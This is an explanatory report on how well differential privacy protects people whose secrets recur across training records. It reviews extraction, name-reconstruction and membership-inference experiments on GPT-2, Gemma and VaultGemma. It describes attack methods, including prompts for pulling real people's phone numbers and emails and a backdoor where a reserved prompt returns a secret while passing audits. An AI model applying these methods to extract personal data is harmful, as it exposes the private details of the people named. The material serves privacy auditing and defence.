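Record-level or user-level protection is enough for many secrets. If a password occurs in only one file and that file is one record, hiding the record hides the password. A person's search history fills many records, but user-level protection covers them because they all come from one contributor. Ponomareva and colleagues take a similar view in their reply to Brown and colleagues, placing record-level and user-level protection on a spectrum that depends on how secrets spread. User-level protection suits secrets tied to one person, but it is not qualitatively stronger than record-level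 protection when, for instance, many people give a chatbot the same secret document.

The problem is the word "widely". A diagnosis known to ten colleagues is a secret by any ordinary standard, but k = 10 is far too many for the proof at ε = 2, where the bound on a diagnosis is already useless at four emails. At ε = 0.1, ten emails can raise a probability of 0.1% to only about 0.27%, apart from a small addition for δ. Whether the stand-in works therefore depends on ε as well as k, so it isn't enough that few people know the fact.

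Counting a record as belonging to more than one person solves only part of the problem. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice writing to Bob, "I hope your recovery from surgery is going well." If the email counts as Alice's alone, protecting Bob's own emails does not hide his surgery. They propose linking each email to its sender and all its recipients, which covers this case. It would not cover emails about someone who never received them, such as one a colleague sends to organise a card for Jane without her knowing.

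### How often people recur in real text

The claim that sensitive facts are rarely repeated can also be tested. Lukas and colleagues used name-tagging software to count how often each distinct personal name occurred in three text collections. On average, a name occurred 4.66 times in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a little over five times in Yelp health reviews, and 11.68 times in a sample of Enron emails.

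Mentions are distributed very unevenly across names, which an average doesn't show. In the court cases, at least 90% of names appeared fewer than three times, which favours the stand-in argument. But the remaining tenth must then average at least 29 appearances each and account for more than 60% of all mentions. Protection that is adequate for the typical name may therefore offer almost nothing to the people mentioned most often.

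The court cases also show how the choice of record creates repetition. Lukas and colleagues treated each numbered fact in a case as a separate record, so an applicant named in ten facts of one case appears in ten records. If they had treated the whole case as one record, the applicant's k for that case would have been 1.

These counts are only a rough guide to k. The software counts "J. Doe" and "John Doe" as two names, and it may merge everyone called John, since many names in the Enron emails are first names only. It also misses sentences that refer to somebody as "she". A name that occurs twelve times may appear with a diagnosis once or never. Some of the most frequent names may belong to judges or executives, whose presence in the data is not secret.

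Contact details are easier to match exactly. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) counted how often individual email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron corpus occurred in the Pile, a large public training collection that includes the Enron emails.

| Occurrences in the Pile | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 (2%) | 564 (2%) |
| 2–3 | 23,173 (27%) | 8,566 (31%) |
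| 4–5 | 15,864 (18%) | 4,323 (16%) |
| 6–13 | 28,192 (33%) | 8,238 (30%) |
| 14 or more | 17,654 (20%) | 5,571 (20%) |

Only about one address in fifty occurs once. More than half occur at least six times, and about 5% occur fifty times or more, so it is far from true that each detail belongs to a single record.

Contact details probably spread further than secrets do, however. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that an address in an email signature recurs in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes one. Much of the repetition may therefore come from the owner's emails, which user-level protection would cover. Protecting those emails would not cover the copies in other people's replies. If Jane emails her manager about her diagnosis and the manager's reply quotes her message, the diagnosis is in records from two contributors, although only Jane wrote about it.

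Web-scale collections contain far more personal details, but researchers know less about how they are distributed. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, estimate that the whole Pile contains about 12.6 million instances of email addresses. They searched the text with software and corrected the total using a sample they checked by hand. The search also found nearly 1.3 million matches for US phone numbers, of which they expect only about 278,000 to be real. One false match is 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, which begins with the area code for Dallas. These totals count instances, so they don't show whether a million people appear about twelve times each or twelve million appear once. Applying group privacy requires the number of records that reveal one fact about one person, which neither this estimate nor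 the Enron counts provide.

Chatbot logs also spread people's information into other people's records. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined conversations in WildChat, a public dataset of exchanges with ChatGPT, and found users disclosing identifiable information about other people as well as themselves. If one of Jane's colleagues asks a chatbot to draft the message about her shifts, her diagnosis also enters the chatbot company's data, in a record the colleague contributed.

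### A patient on a ward

Hospital notes are the clearest example of how protecting contributors fails to protect subjects, because nearly everything in a patient's file is about the patient but written by someone else. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* analysed 60,127 notes from 6,313 patient encounters, an average of about 9.5 per encounter. If each note is protected at ε = 2, the joint guarantee for nine notes about one patient is ε = 18.

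The notes are also far from independent. Residents, who are doctors in training, copied 50% of the text in their notes, typed 16% directly and took the rest from templates. Senior doctors copied less, about 17%. In a separate analysis, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that 45.9% of duplicated text came from a note by a different author. A guarantee for everything one doctor wrote would therefore not cover the same sentences in other doctors' notes. Copied sentences also come close to the worst case for group privacy.

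Unlike the company with Jane's emails, hospitals file notes under the patient, so a developer could treat each patient's whole file as the protected item and would not need the stand-in. This would cover the diagnosis everywhere in the file, however many doctors had copied it, but not a message between two nurses about the patient or a note in a sister's file saying that the same disease runs in the family.

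## Extraction experiments on models trained with and without differential privacy

The group privacy bound is too loose at common values of ε to predict what an attacker would get from a real model, so researchers have attacked models directly. Some train models on real text and count the personal details they can extract. Others plant invented details a known number of times and try to recover them, which tests the effect of repetition more cleanly.

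### When one contributor repeats a sentence

Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, trained a small next-word predictor on 140 million sentences by 4.4 million Reddit users. They then ran the model on its training text and collected the passages that it predicted correctly and that only one user had written. The model trained without differential privacy produced 3,757 such passages. Most of the longer ones were notices that bots had posted repeatedly, in one case 5,377 times.

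When they then trained with user-level differential privacy, all the heavily repeated bot sentences disappeared. No passage remained at ε = 3.28, and only 30 remained at ε = 26.4. The private models also predicted ordinary text less well. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model chooses between at each step, was 69 without privacy, 97 at ε = 26.4 and 290 at ε = 3.28.

So user-level protection seems to work well when all the repetition comes from one contributor. But the test leaves out people in Jane's position, because Inan and colleagues excluded passages that several users had written, reasoning that many contributors can provide "plausible deniability". If ten colleagues mention Jane's diagnosis in the same words, the test doesn't count the passage.

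The study also showed that some correct predictions are not leaks. A model trained only on Google News predicted 159 of the single-user Reddit passages, so any count of leaks has to subtract what a model could produce without the private text.

### Names in court cases, emails and reviews

Lukas and colleagues made that subtraction and looked for personal identifiers, regardless of who had written them. Their early results, from 2023, are on GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned it on the European court cases, the Enron emails and the Yelp health reviews, once without differential privacy and once with DP-SGD at ε = 8. They call the guarantee sentence-level, although average record length ranged from 88 tokens in the court cases to 346 in the emails.

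Lukas and colleagues tried three attacks, which differ in how much the attacker already knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data. They sent each model about 15,000 queries with an empty prompt, collected about 4 million tokens of output, and used name-tagging software to list the people mentioned. They discarded every name that also appeared in 13 million tokens from the public GPT-2, since the model may have learned it before fine-tuning.

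In reconstruction, the attacker tries to fill in a name that has been blanked out of a sentence from the training data. An earlier method, which Inan and colleagues called the tab attack after the key that accepts a suggestion in an email program, uses only the words before the gap. Lukas and colleagues also used the words after it. They sampled 64 continuations from the model, collected the names in them, put each name into the sentence, and chose the one that made the whole sentence most probable. In inference, the attacker only has to choose the right name from a list of candidates that includes it.

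These results are for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Each cell gives the figure without differential privacy, then the figure at ε = 8.

| Attack on people's names | Court cases | Enron emails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of all names recovered | 23.0% → 3.0% | 7.2% → 2.3% | 13.6% → 6.5% |
| Extraction: share of output names that were in the data | 29.6% → 2.9% | 35.4% → 11.6% | 14.3% → 7.7% |
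| Reconstruction: correct name | 18.27% → 0.55% | 12.68% → 0.55% | 1.69% → 0.35% |
| Inference: correct name out of 100 | 70.1% → 8.3% | 50.5% → 3.8% | 28.3% → 4.3% |
| Inference: correct name out of 500 | 51.0% → 3.7% | 34.1% → 1.9% | 15.6% → 1.9% |

On the court cases, extraction recovered roughly 3,700 names from the unprotected model and 480 from the private one. Nearly a third of the names in the unprotected model's output were real, compared with about one in 34 for the private model, so an attacker has little reason to believe a name in the private model's output. Private training helped much less on the health reviews, where the attack still recovered almost half as many names from the private model as from the unprotected one.

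Larger models leaked more when trained without differential privacy. The attack recovered 9% of the names in the court data from the smallest GPT-2 and 23% from the large one. With differential privacy, it recovered about 3% at every size. This is mildly encouraging for larger models, but the largest one tested had 774 million parameters.

Private training almost stopped reconstruction from working, and Lukas and colleagues consider the remaining leakage too small for a practical attack. Inference weakened too, but on the private court-case model it still picked the right name from 500 candidates 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. Inference is also the most relevant attack for Jane's company, because a staff list is easy to obtain. Someone who knows that an unnamed employee takes Thursdays off for MS treatment could use the model to pick the most likely name from the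 list.

None of these results violate the guarantee, which is very weak at ε = 8. Even for a name in a single record, it allows the chance of a correct guess to rise from 1% to above 99.9%. The low figures in the table come from how DP-SGD behaves in practice, and the theorem would permit much worse ones.

### How leakage grew with repetition

Lukas and colleagues grouped the names by how often each occurred in the training data and counted how often the model produced them. A name that occurred twice as often was produced about twice as often. Models trained with differential privacy produced names about ten times less often at every frequency. If both patterns hold, such a model produces a name that occurs 50 times in its training data about as often as an unprotected model produces one that occurs five times.

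Names that occurred only once sometimes came out of the unprotected models but never out of the private ones. The 3% average for the court cases therefore overstates the risk to people named once and understates it for everyone else. This pattern is expected given the gap between records and people, but leakage grew with repetition far more slowly than the exponential rate that group privacy allows. It also grew more slowly than in earlier work on deduplication by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, who found that memorisation rises faster than in proportion to the number of copies. Lukas and colleagues note that the earlier work used models trained from scratch and counted arbitrary passages.

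Long identifiers generally came out of the unprotected models but not the private ones. The Enron emails contain long phone numbers, but the private model produced none of the real ones. Email addresses of similar length were an exception, probably because an address usually contains its owner's name and so is easier to predict.

### Membership inference and scrubbing

Training with differential privacy almost completely prevented membership inference on the court cases. Lukas and colleagues measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.96 for the unprotected model and about 0.5 for the private one. Yet extraction still recovered 3% of the names from the private model, and name inference picked the right one out of 100 in 8% of cases, so an attacker could still sometimes tell whom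 a record was about.

Scrubbing, which here means replacing every identifier the tagging software finds with a blank, had nearly the opposite effect. Extraction and reconstruction fell to 0% and inference to 1%, the level of guessing, but the membership score was still 0.82. Scrubbing and private training together brought every attack to chance. On the court cases, perplexity was 9 for the unprotected model, 14 with private training, and 16 with scrubbing, with or without private training.

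The 0% may leave out some leaked names, because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the data and to detect names in the output. A name that it missed in the training data would probably go unnoticed in the output as well. They acknowledge this and cite a test on hand-annotated court cases, in which similar software found between 77% and 93% of identifiers.

### What the GPT-2 experiments leave open

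The experiments show that record-level private training can leave names recoverable, and that the recoverable names are those that recur, but they cannot show that repetition alone is the cause. A name that occurs 50 times in court cases may belong to a judge, appear in many different kinds of sentence, or simply be common, and any of these could make it easier for the model to produce. Separating these causes would require training on the same data several times and changing only the number of records that mention a person.

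The attacks also targeted names, while Jane's secret is her illness. The software tagged 21 types of detail, including dates and company names, but not illnesses. Lukas and colleagues point out that a name alone, if extracted from a cancer ward's notes, implies that the person had cancer. Extracting a name from office emails mostly reveals that somebody wrote to or about that person.

Later tests on other models also generally show that some identifiers can be extracted after private fine-tuning. *PATCH* (2025) repeated this kind of test at ε = 8, 4 and 1 and still recovered some personal details at ε = 1, usually a few per cent of the total or less. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model, with differential privacy and attacked it by manipulating the model's internal signals. On the Enron emails, the attack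 raised the number of recovered email addresses from 91 to 112, with the largest gain in names.

The same experiment recovered more than 500 phone numbers from the private Enron model, whereas Lukas and colleagues had found none. But GPT-Neo had already been trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails, so some of the numbers may come from that earlier training, which had no privacy protection.

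### Planting the same detail up to 50 times

The most direct test so far of how repetition affects extraction is *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026). Noor, Lyu and Jiang planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each inside a short passage, and assigned each value to appear 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave the model the exact text that preceded each value and counted a success if the value appeared in the reply.

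They trained each of four small models in three ways: normally, with the clipping step of DP-SGD but no noise, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. They kept everything else the same, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table shows how many copies the attack needed to recover at least half of the values. The last column gives accuracy, without privacy and then with DP-SGD, on the ordinary task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

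| Model | Normal training | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 | Accuracy on the sentence task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | nothing recovered | 78.8% → 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | nothing recovered | 86.5% → 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | nothing recovered | 74.6% → 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | more than 50 | more than 50 | nothing recovered | 54.1% → 32.4% |

Without differential privacy, the attack on Gemma 2 recovered 47% of the values planted five times and 88% of those planted ten times. To check that this difference did not depend on which values were in which group, Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 values 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 times in separate training runs of Gemma 2. Recovery rose from 0% to 36%, 90%, 95% and 98%. This experiment, which the GPT-2 study lacked, shows that repetition by itself makes a detail recoverable, but they ran it only without differential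 privacy.

Clipping alone gave uneven protection. In Llama, it lowered the recovery rate at 20 copies from 95% to 39%, but at 50 copies the attack recovered every value. In Gemma 3, the recovery rate at 50 copies was higher with clipping (83%) than without it (62%).

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only its original training data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without differential privacy, the attack recovered 46% of the values they had planted 50 times.

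Under full DP-SGD the attack recovered no values in 9,600 attempts, even when allowed ten random replies for each value. Further runs at ε = 3 and ε = 8, with 1, 10 and 50 copies, also yielded none. The group privacy bound for 50 copies at ε = 5 is ε = 250, which is too weak to rule anything out, so the model resisted the attack far better than its guarantee required. All 960 attempts at 50 copies failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% if the attempts are treated as independent.

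This is strong evidence that ordinary private training can suppress repeated strings, but three features of the design limit what we can conclude about Jane. The ten planted copies were identical, like one email sent ten times, while her colleagues wrote ten different emails. The identical copies probably made the test harder for the defence, since the attacker also had the exact wording before the value. But email addresses and phone numbers are harder to guess than a diagnosis, and no real phone number came out of the private Enron model in the GPT-2 experiments either.

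The third feature is how much accuracy the model lost. An attack will not recover much training data from a model that has learned little from it. VaultGemma's accuracy on the sentence task fell to 32%, about what random guessing among three answers would give. Gemma 2 is more informative, because it kept 74% accuracy and the attack still recovered nothing.

*Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) describes a smaller test in which one secret, "My ID is 341752", was planted ten times in the training data. After normal training, the model ranked that number at or near the top of the million possible six-digit numbers. Defences that concentrate on sensitive passages pushed it well down the ranking, but the test used only one level of repetition, so it cannot show how their protection changes when a secret is repeated more often.

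### Invented facts and wrong answers

Short facts resemble a diagnosis more than phone numbers do. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) planted invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, in the training data. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass, over 15 passes. They counted a fact as learned when GPT-2 gave the right answer a probability of at least one half. They wanted to know when a private model can still learn something useful, but the same measurement applies to what an attacker could extract.

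When trained without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass through the training data. At ε = 1,311, which is so large that it gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, the paper reports the threshold as 30 appearances in one place and 7 in another. At ε = 30 the model needed 60 appearances, and at ε = 13 or 6 it learned nothing even at 60. GPT-2 trained from random parameters needed 30 appearances at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at any stricter setting.

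The study separates rare facts from repeated ones, and it found that moderate noise can block both. This is again more protection than the proof guarantees. Sixty copies at ε = 6 give a group ε of 360, so an ideal observer of the whole training run might easily detect the fact. The finished model still fails to state it, plausibly because the noise disturbs tens of millions of parameters at once, and the model can use the fact only if the rest of it still works.

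The experiment was tiny, however, with five facts at each level and 580 planted sentences in each pass, which is less text than anyone would use to fine-tune a useful private model. So it doesn't show that a fact needs 60 mentions before a private model can reveal it.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with each block of 512 tokens as a record. Among them were 124 articles on AI topics that mostly did not exist when GPT-J was trained. They chose overlapping articles, such as those on the company DeepSeek and its chatbot, so that some facts would appear in more than one record. Software checked the claims in articles the model wrote on these topics. It judged 37.7% correct after fine-tuning without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original GPT-J, which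 had not been trained on the articles, scored 32.9%. At ε = 8, a few overlapping articles had little visible effect.

The result was different for VaultGemma, which was trained on far more text. At ε = 2, it scored 43.2% on the same AI topics, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3, which Google trained without differential privacy, and 27.7% for GPT-2 XL, whose training data predates most of them. Much of VaultGemma's lead over GPT-2 XL may come from better model design, but it could hardly have answered questions about new products without learning about them from its training data. Evidently, a model can learn information that recurs across enough records despite record-level protection. This is useful when the information is about a chatbot, but the training algorithm treats information about a much-discussed private person the same way.

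The private models in these tests filled gaps in what they had learned with false statements, and they tended to repeat the same false statement. Ramesh and colleagues trace this to the noise, which spreads the model's probability over more candidate tokens, including wrong ones. An attacker who asks twice and gets the same answer has therefore confirmed little. A private model might also attribute the wrong illness to Jane, and differential privacy does not protect her against that.

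### Secrets that are easy to guess

The group privacy bound protects a phone number over more records than a diagnosis, because a phone number is harder to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, turned this into a rule. They measure how unpredictable a secret is in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of its single most likely value. Suppose an attacker may submit a list of m guesses, and we want the chance of success to stay below τ, where τ is at most one half. For a guarantee with δ = 0, it is enough that the secret has at least

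1.44 · ε + log₂(m/τ)

bits. With one guess, τ = 1% and ε = 5, that comes to 13.9 bits. A random nine-digit number has 29.9 bits and is safe. An illness drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones has 10 bits, so the guarantee does not cover it even if only one record mentions it. For k records, kε replaces ε, and the nine-digit number stays safe for three records but not for four.

Che and colleagues include the rest of the training data in the attacker's prior knowledge, so any paraphrase of the secret elsewhere counts as something the attacker could have known. If nine other emails state Jane's diagnosis, the chance of guessing it without the tenth is close to 100%, and a model's disclosure of it does not count as extraction. The definition is consistent, but it excludes this disclosure from the measurement without preventing it.

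They also calculated the worst case for exact copies, using any score between 0 and 1 for how well a model has learned a record. At ε = 1, the average score with the record in training can differ from the average without it by at most 0.46 for one copy and 0.63 for two, whereas the general group rule would allow 0.76 for two. A noisy count of the copies, much like the published count of emails about Jane, reaches this limit. For ten copies the limit is already above 0.99, so the better bound helps only when there are very few copies.

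### Why membership tests can miss a repeated fact

Companies often check a private model with membership inference, because it is quick and matches the definition of differential privacy. Several of these experiments suggest that it predicts extraction poorly. Noor and colleagues tested whether membership scores could predict which planted values the extraction attack would recover from models trained without noise. The best score had an AUC of 0.69. A stronger recent membership attack had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance, even though in a separate audit it had distinguished training records from others with an AUC above 0.96 for several models.

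Che and colleagues built a more extreme case by modifying language models so that one reserved prompt returns a secret word for word. Standard audits found nothing wrong with the models. The attack requires a dishonest trainer who also controls how the model runs, so it is weak evidence about accidental leaks, but it proves that passing a membership test does not rule out extraction.

*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, September 2026) is a large audit of artificial text that a company might publish in place of its real records. Using clinical notes, posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legislation, it tested whether an attacker who sees only the artificial text, and sometimes extra reference data, can tell that a particular record was in the original collection. When the generator was fine-tuned without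 differential privacy, the best attack usually reached an AUC of about 0.8. With differential privacy at ε between 0.5 and 4, the AUC fell to 0.59 on average.

Sun and colleagues also report that the leakage remaining under private fine-tuning is concentrated in few records, with the most exposed tenth typically accounting for about 40% of it. They call this suggestive, but even that may overstate the evidence. Each record's score is based on only one or two generated texts that used it, so the scores contain a lot of random error. If all records were equally safe and the scores varied only by normally distributed error around zero, the top tenth would still hold about 44% of the positive total. The records at the top also changed from one release to the next, and no property of a record predicted its place, as one would expect from random error.

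Their comparison of unusual records with ordinary ones is more reliable, because they mixed both kinds in one pool and attacked them under the same conditions. For the drug posts at ε = 4, the attack's AUC was 0.13 higher for unusual records than for ordinary ones, though the margin of error puts the difference between 0.02 and 0.24.

This audit tests whether a record was in the data, not what can be recovered about a person it mentions. Sun and colleagues inserted each target record once. Records with near-duplicates elsewhere in the collection tended weakly to be less exposed, with a correlation of about −0.17. That makes sense for membership, because a similar record can account for what the attacker sees. Ten similar emails about Jane would make it harder to tell whether any one of them was in the data. But the experiments with planted values show that repetition makes the content the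 emails share easier to recover, at least from a model trained without noise.

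## Tests of VaultGemma, a language model trained privately from the start

Google trained VaultGemma on web pages, code and scientific articles, in which personal details recur as often as people happened to repeat them. In the experiments with planted details, by contrast, the researchers decided how often each detail occurred. Google released the model in September 2025 and described it as the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy from the ground up. Google's engineers found no copying of its training text in their tests. A university group then found that it completed 7.6% of a different set of passages word for word.

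### From documents to sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma*, some documents entered the training mixture up to seven times because the engineers gave better sources more weight. Documents from most sources entered fewer than three times. Each copy counts separately, so a short page that entered seven times has a joint ε of 14, even if no other page repeats its content.

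Packing documents into sequences of equal length makes the number of records about a person depend partly on chance. If ten short messages about Jane Doe's illness landed next to one another, they could share one sequence, and a single guarantee at ε = 2 would cover them all. If they were scattered through the collection, they would occupy ten sequences. The guarantee is also defined only after packing, since its neighbouring datasets differ in one finished sequence, which is blank in one of them. Deleting a whole document from the sources could shift the boundaries of the sequences packed after it, so ε = 2 doesn't translate directly into a guarantee about documents, let alone people.

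VaultGemma was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens because shorter sequences need less computing, which left room for the very large batches that private training depends on. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Amer Sinha and Ryan McKenna call the sequence a natural unit for this mixture of texts, but say user-level protection would be better where data map clearly to users. Web pages seldom come with such a mapping, and even a perfect one would identify the people who wrote the pages, not the people mentioned in them.

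### How much one sequence can contribute

VaultGemma's published settings allow a rough comparison between one sequence's effect on the model and the noise. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. Each batch holds about 518,000 of them, so a given sequence has about a 0.004% chance of entering any one batch and enters about four on average over 100,000 steps. Each time, clipping limits the size of its gradient to the threshold C. If all four gradients point the same way, they add up to about 4C. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.614C per step in any one direction, which accumulates to about 194C over the whole run.

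| Sequences that repeat the same text | Combined push, as a multiple of the accumulated noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 21 |

The calculation assumes that every copy of a text has its full effect in the same direction throughout training, which real text will not quite do. It also doesn't directly predict what the finished model will write. As a rough estimate, though, a text has to recur dozens of times before its effect is as large as the noise.

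Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, "VaultGemma essentially does not know that fact", because its answers will resemble those of a model that never trained on the sequence. But if many sequences contain relevant information, they say, the model will in general be able to provide it.

The first statement goes a little beyond the theorem. At ε = 2, one sequence could in principle raise the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 89%, although so large a change is implausible because the sequence's push is only 2% of the noise. The second statement doesn't define how many sequences count as many. *Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a celebrity's street address that leaked and then appeared in several publications. By the rough calculation, several copies would not count as many if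 each appeared in only one sequence, but a leaked address tends to spread further.

On its product page for *VaultGemma*, Google DeepMind promises training that prevents the leaking of "training data examples" and says that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance", but doesn't distinguish between protecting a record and protecting the people it mentions. A reader who takes an "example" to mean a person's information would expect far more protection than the guarantee provides.

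### Google's memorization test

Google's engineers tested VaultGemma for copying by asking it to continue about a million training passages, spread evenly across the training corpora, for 50 tokens each. It reproduced none of them, either exactly or approximately.

Older Gemma models, which Google trained without differential privacy, did reproduce some passages from their training data. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the rate was about 1% for the 2-billion-parameter version of the first Gemma, 0.04% for Gemma 2 of the same size, and 0.0005% for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. In a sample of a million passages, that comes to about 10,000, 400 and 5.

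Gemma 2 is the fairest comparison, because Google trained VaultGemma on the same data with the same older recipe, although VaultGemma has only half as many parameters. The drop from 400 copied passages to none is large. However, changes to the recipe had already reduced copying to about five passages in a million in Gemma 3, which has no privacy guarantee, so a score near zero on this test doesn't show that a model is private.

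### What private training cost

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 and with the largest GPT-2. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
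| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, VaultGemma scored 26%, about what guessing among four options would give.

TriviaQA is the most relevant test here because it measures factual recall. The answers to trivia questions presumably appear on many web pages, yet VaultGemma answered only about one in nine correctly. So "in general" is too strong, at least for a model of this size. VaultGemma evidently fails to give many facts that recur in its training data when asked for them.

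Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern on science topics whose Wikipedia articles date from after 2020. On these topics, 39.5% of the claims in VaultGemma's articles were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2. GPT-2, which had not seen the Wikipedia articles, scored 39.1%. But VaultGemma scored far higher than GPT-2 on AI products, plausibly because many more pages discuss products such as DALL-E than follicular drug delivery, one of the science topics. GPT-2 could also have learned some of the science from older texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

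### Passages chosen because they recur

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi of the University of Illinois ran a test much like Google's on different passages. They argued that a random sample is mostly text that occurs once, which even ordinary models rarely memorize, and that an attacker would target other text. They started from about 15,000 passages in a public benchmark built from the Pile.

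Each 100-token passage had to occur at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens had to be followed by the same 50 every time. That continuation could not repeat itself or already appear in the opening, and a model had to be able to produce it from some prompt. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained.

| Model | Exact copy, one try | At most 10% different, one try | Exact copy in at least one of five tries |
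|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

VaultGemma copied about 1,100 passages exactly, roughly 30% fewer than Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2. Five random tries raised the copying rate by more than a quarter for VaultGemma and by about the same for Gemma 2, so private training gave no extra protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Private training helped somewhat more with longer copies. When the models had to produce 75 tokens, VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3% and Gemma 2's to 7.8%.

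### Why both results can be right

The two results are consistent with each other and with the guarantee, which at ε = 2 limits the effect of one sequence. For a passage that recurs in hundreds of sequences, the group privacy bound is too loose to rule anything out, and the rough calculation suggests that the combined contribution of those sequences would be several times larger than the noise.

VaultGemma reproduced no passages in Google's test of a million samples, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million. If it completes 7.6% of passages like those in the Illinois set, Google's sample can have contained at most about 40 of them. Gemma 2 would have completed about four of those 40, but it reproduced some 400 passages in Google's test. So nearly all the passages that Gemma 2 reproduced must have been of another kind, probably ones that recur much less often,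 and VaultGemma reproduced none of these.

This inference assumes that the two research groups scored copies in the same way, and that Gemma 2 was tested on much the same sample. If it holds, private training protected moderately repeated text far more than we would expect from the 30% in the Illinois test, but gave rather little protection to the most heavily repeated text. A person's exposure then depends on how often their information is repeated. Jane's ten emails would probably count as moderately repeated, while information about a person whom hundreds of web pages discuss in similar words could count as heavily repeated.

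### What the 7.6% includes

Diwan and colleagues did not have access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contains their passages. The count in the Pile is also in some doubt. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models* (2025) uses a subset of what is apparently the same benchmark and describes every passage in it as occurring only once. One of the two descriptions must be wrong for the passages they share. Either way, a count in the Pile doesn't reliably show how often a passage occurs in Google's larger and more recent collection.

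A model can also complete some text easily without having memorized it, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge when they criticise Google's sample for the same weakness. For example, one passage that VaultGemma completed comes from the template that Apple's programming software places in new iPhone apps. Many programs contain it with small variations, and reproducing it harms nobody. The requirement that a model could already produce each continuation also favours passages that are easy to complete. The 7.6% rate therefore applies to text selected this way, not to web pages in general.

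The test had no control, such as similar passages written after Google collected its data, to show how many passages a model can complete by prediction alone. Without one, the gap between the models is ambiguous. VaultGemma is a weaker language model than Gemma 2, so it may have completed fewer passages partly because it predicts ordinary text less well.

One example, however, is hard to explain by prediction. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters that programs compute to identify a file, VaultGemma produced the second half exactly. The chance of guessing 20 such characters is less than one in 10²⁴, so the string was almost certainly in the training data. If Google's guarantee is correct, the string must also have been there repeatedly, because the guarantee limits the chance of copying an unguessable string to about one in nine billion if it was in one training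 sequence and about one in 48,000 if it was in seven.

Hashes of widely used files can appear in thousands of software projects, so it is unsurprising that this string recurs. The result matters for privacy because it shows that VaultGemma can reproduce an arbitrary string exactly if enough records repeat it. The training algorithm would treat an equally widespread phone number the same way.

### Details of real people

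Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for personal details directly. They wrote six prompts, such as "You can reach Mark at phone number:", and filled in one of ten common first names. They sent 200 queries and searched the web for the details the model returned. In two cases they confirmed that the details belonged to real people.

In the case the testers describe, VaultGemma supplied a surname, a phone number, an email address at Westminster City Council in London, and a web address. The testers found someone with that surname who works for the council, and they confirmed that the email address exists. They checked only the country code of the phone number, which was correct.

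This is much weaker evidence than the hash. Both names are very common in Britain, the council is a large employer, and staff email addresses usually follow a fixed pattern, so a model that has learned the pattern could produce a working address by chance. Diwan and colleagues say the finding is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

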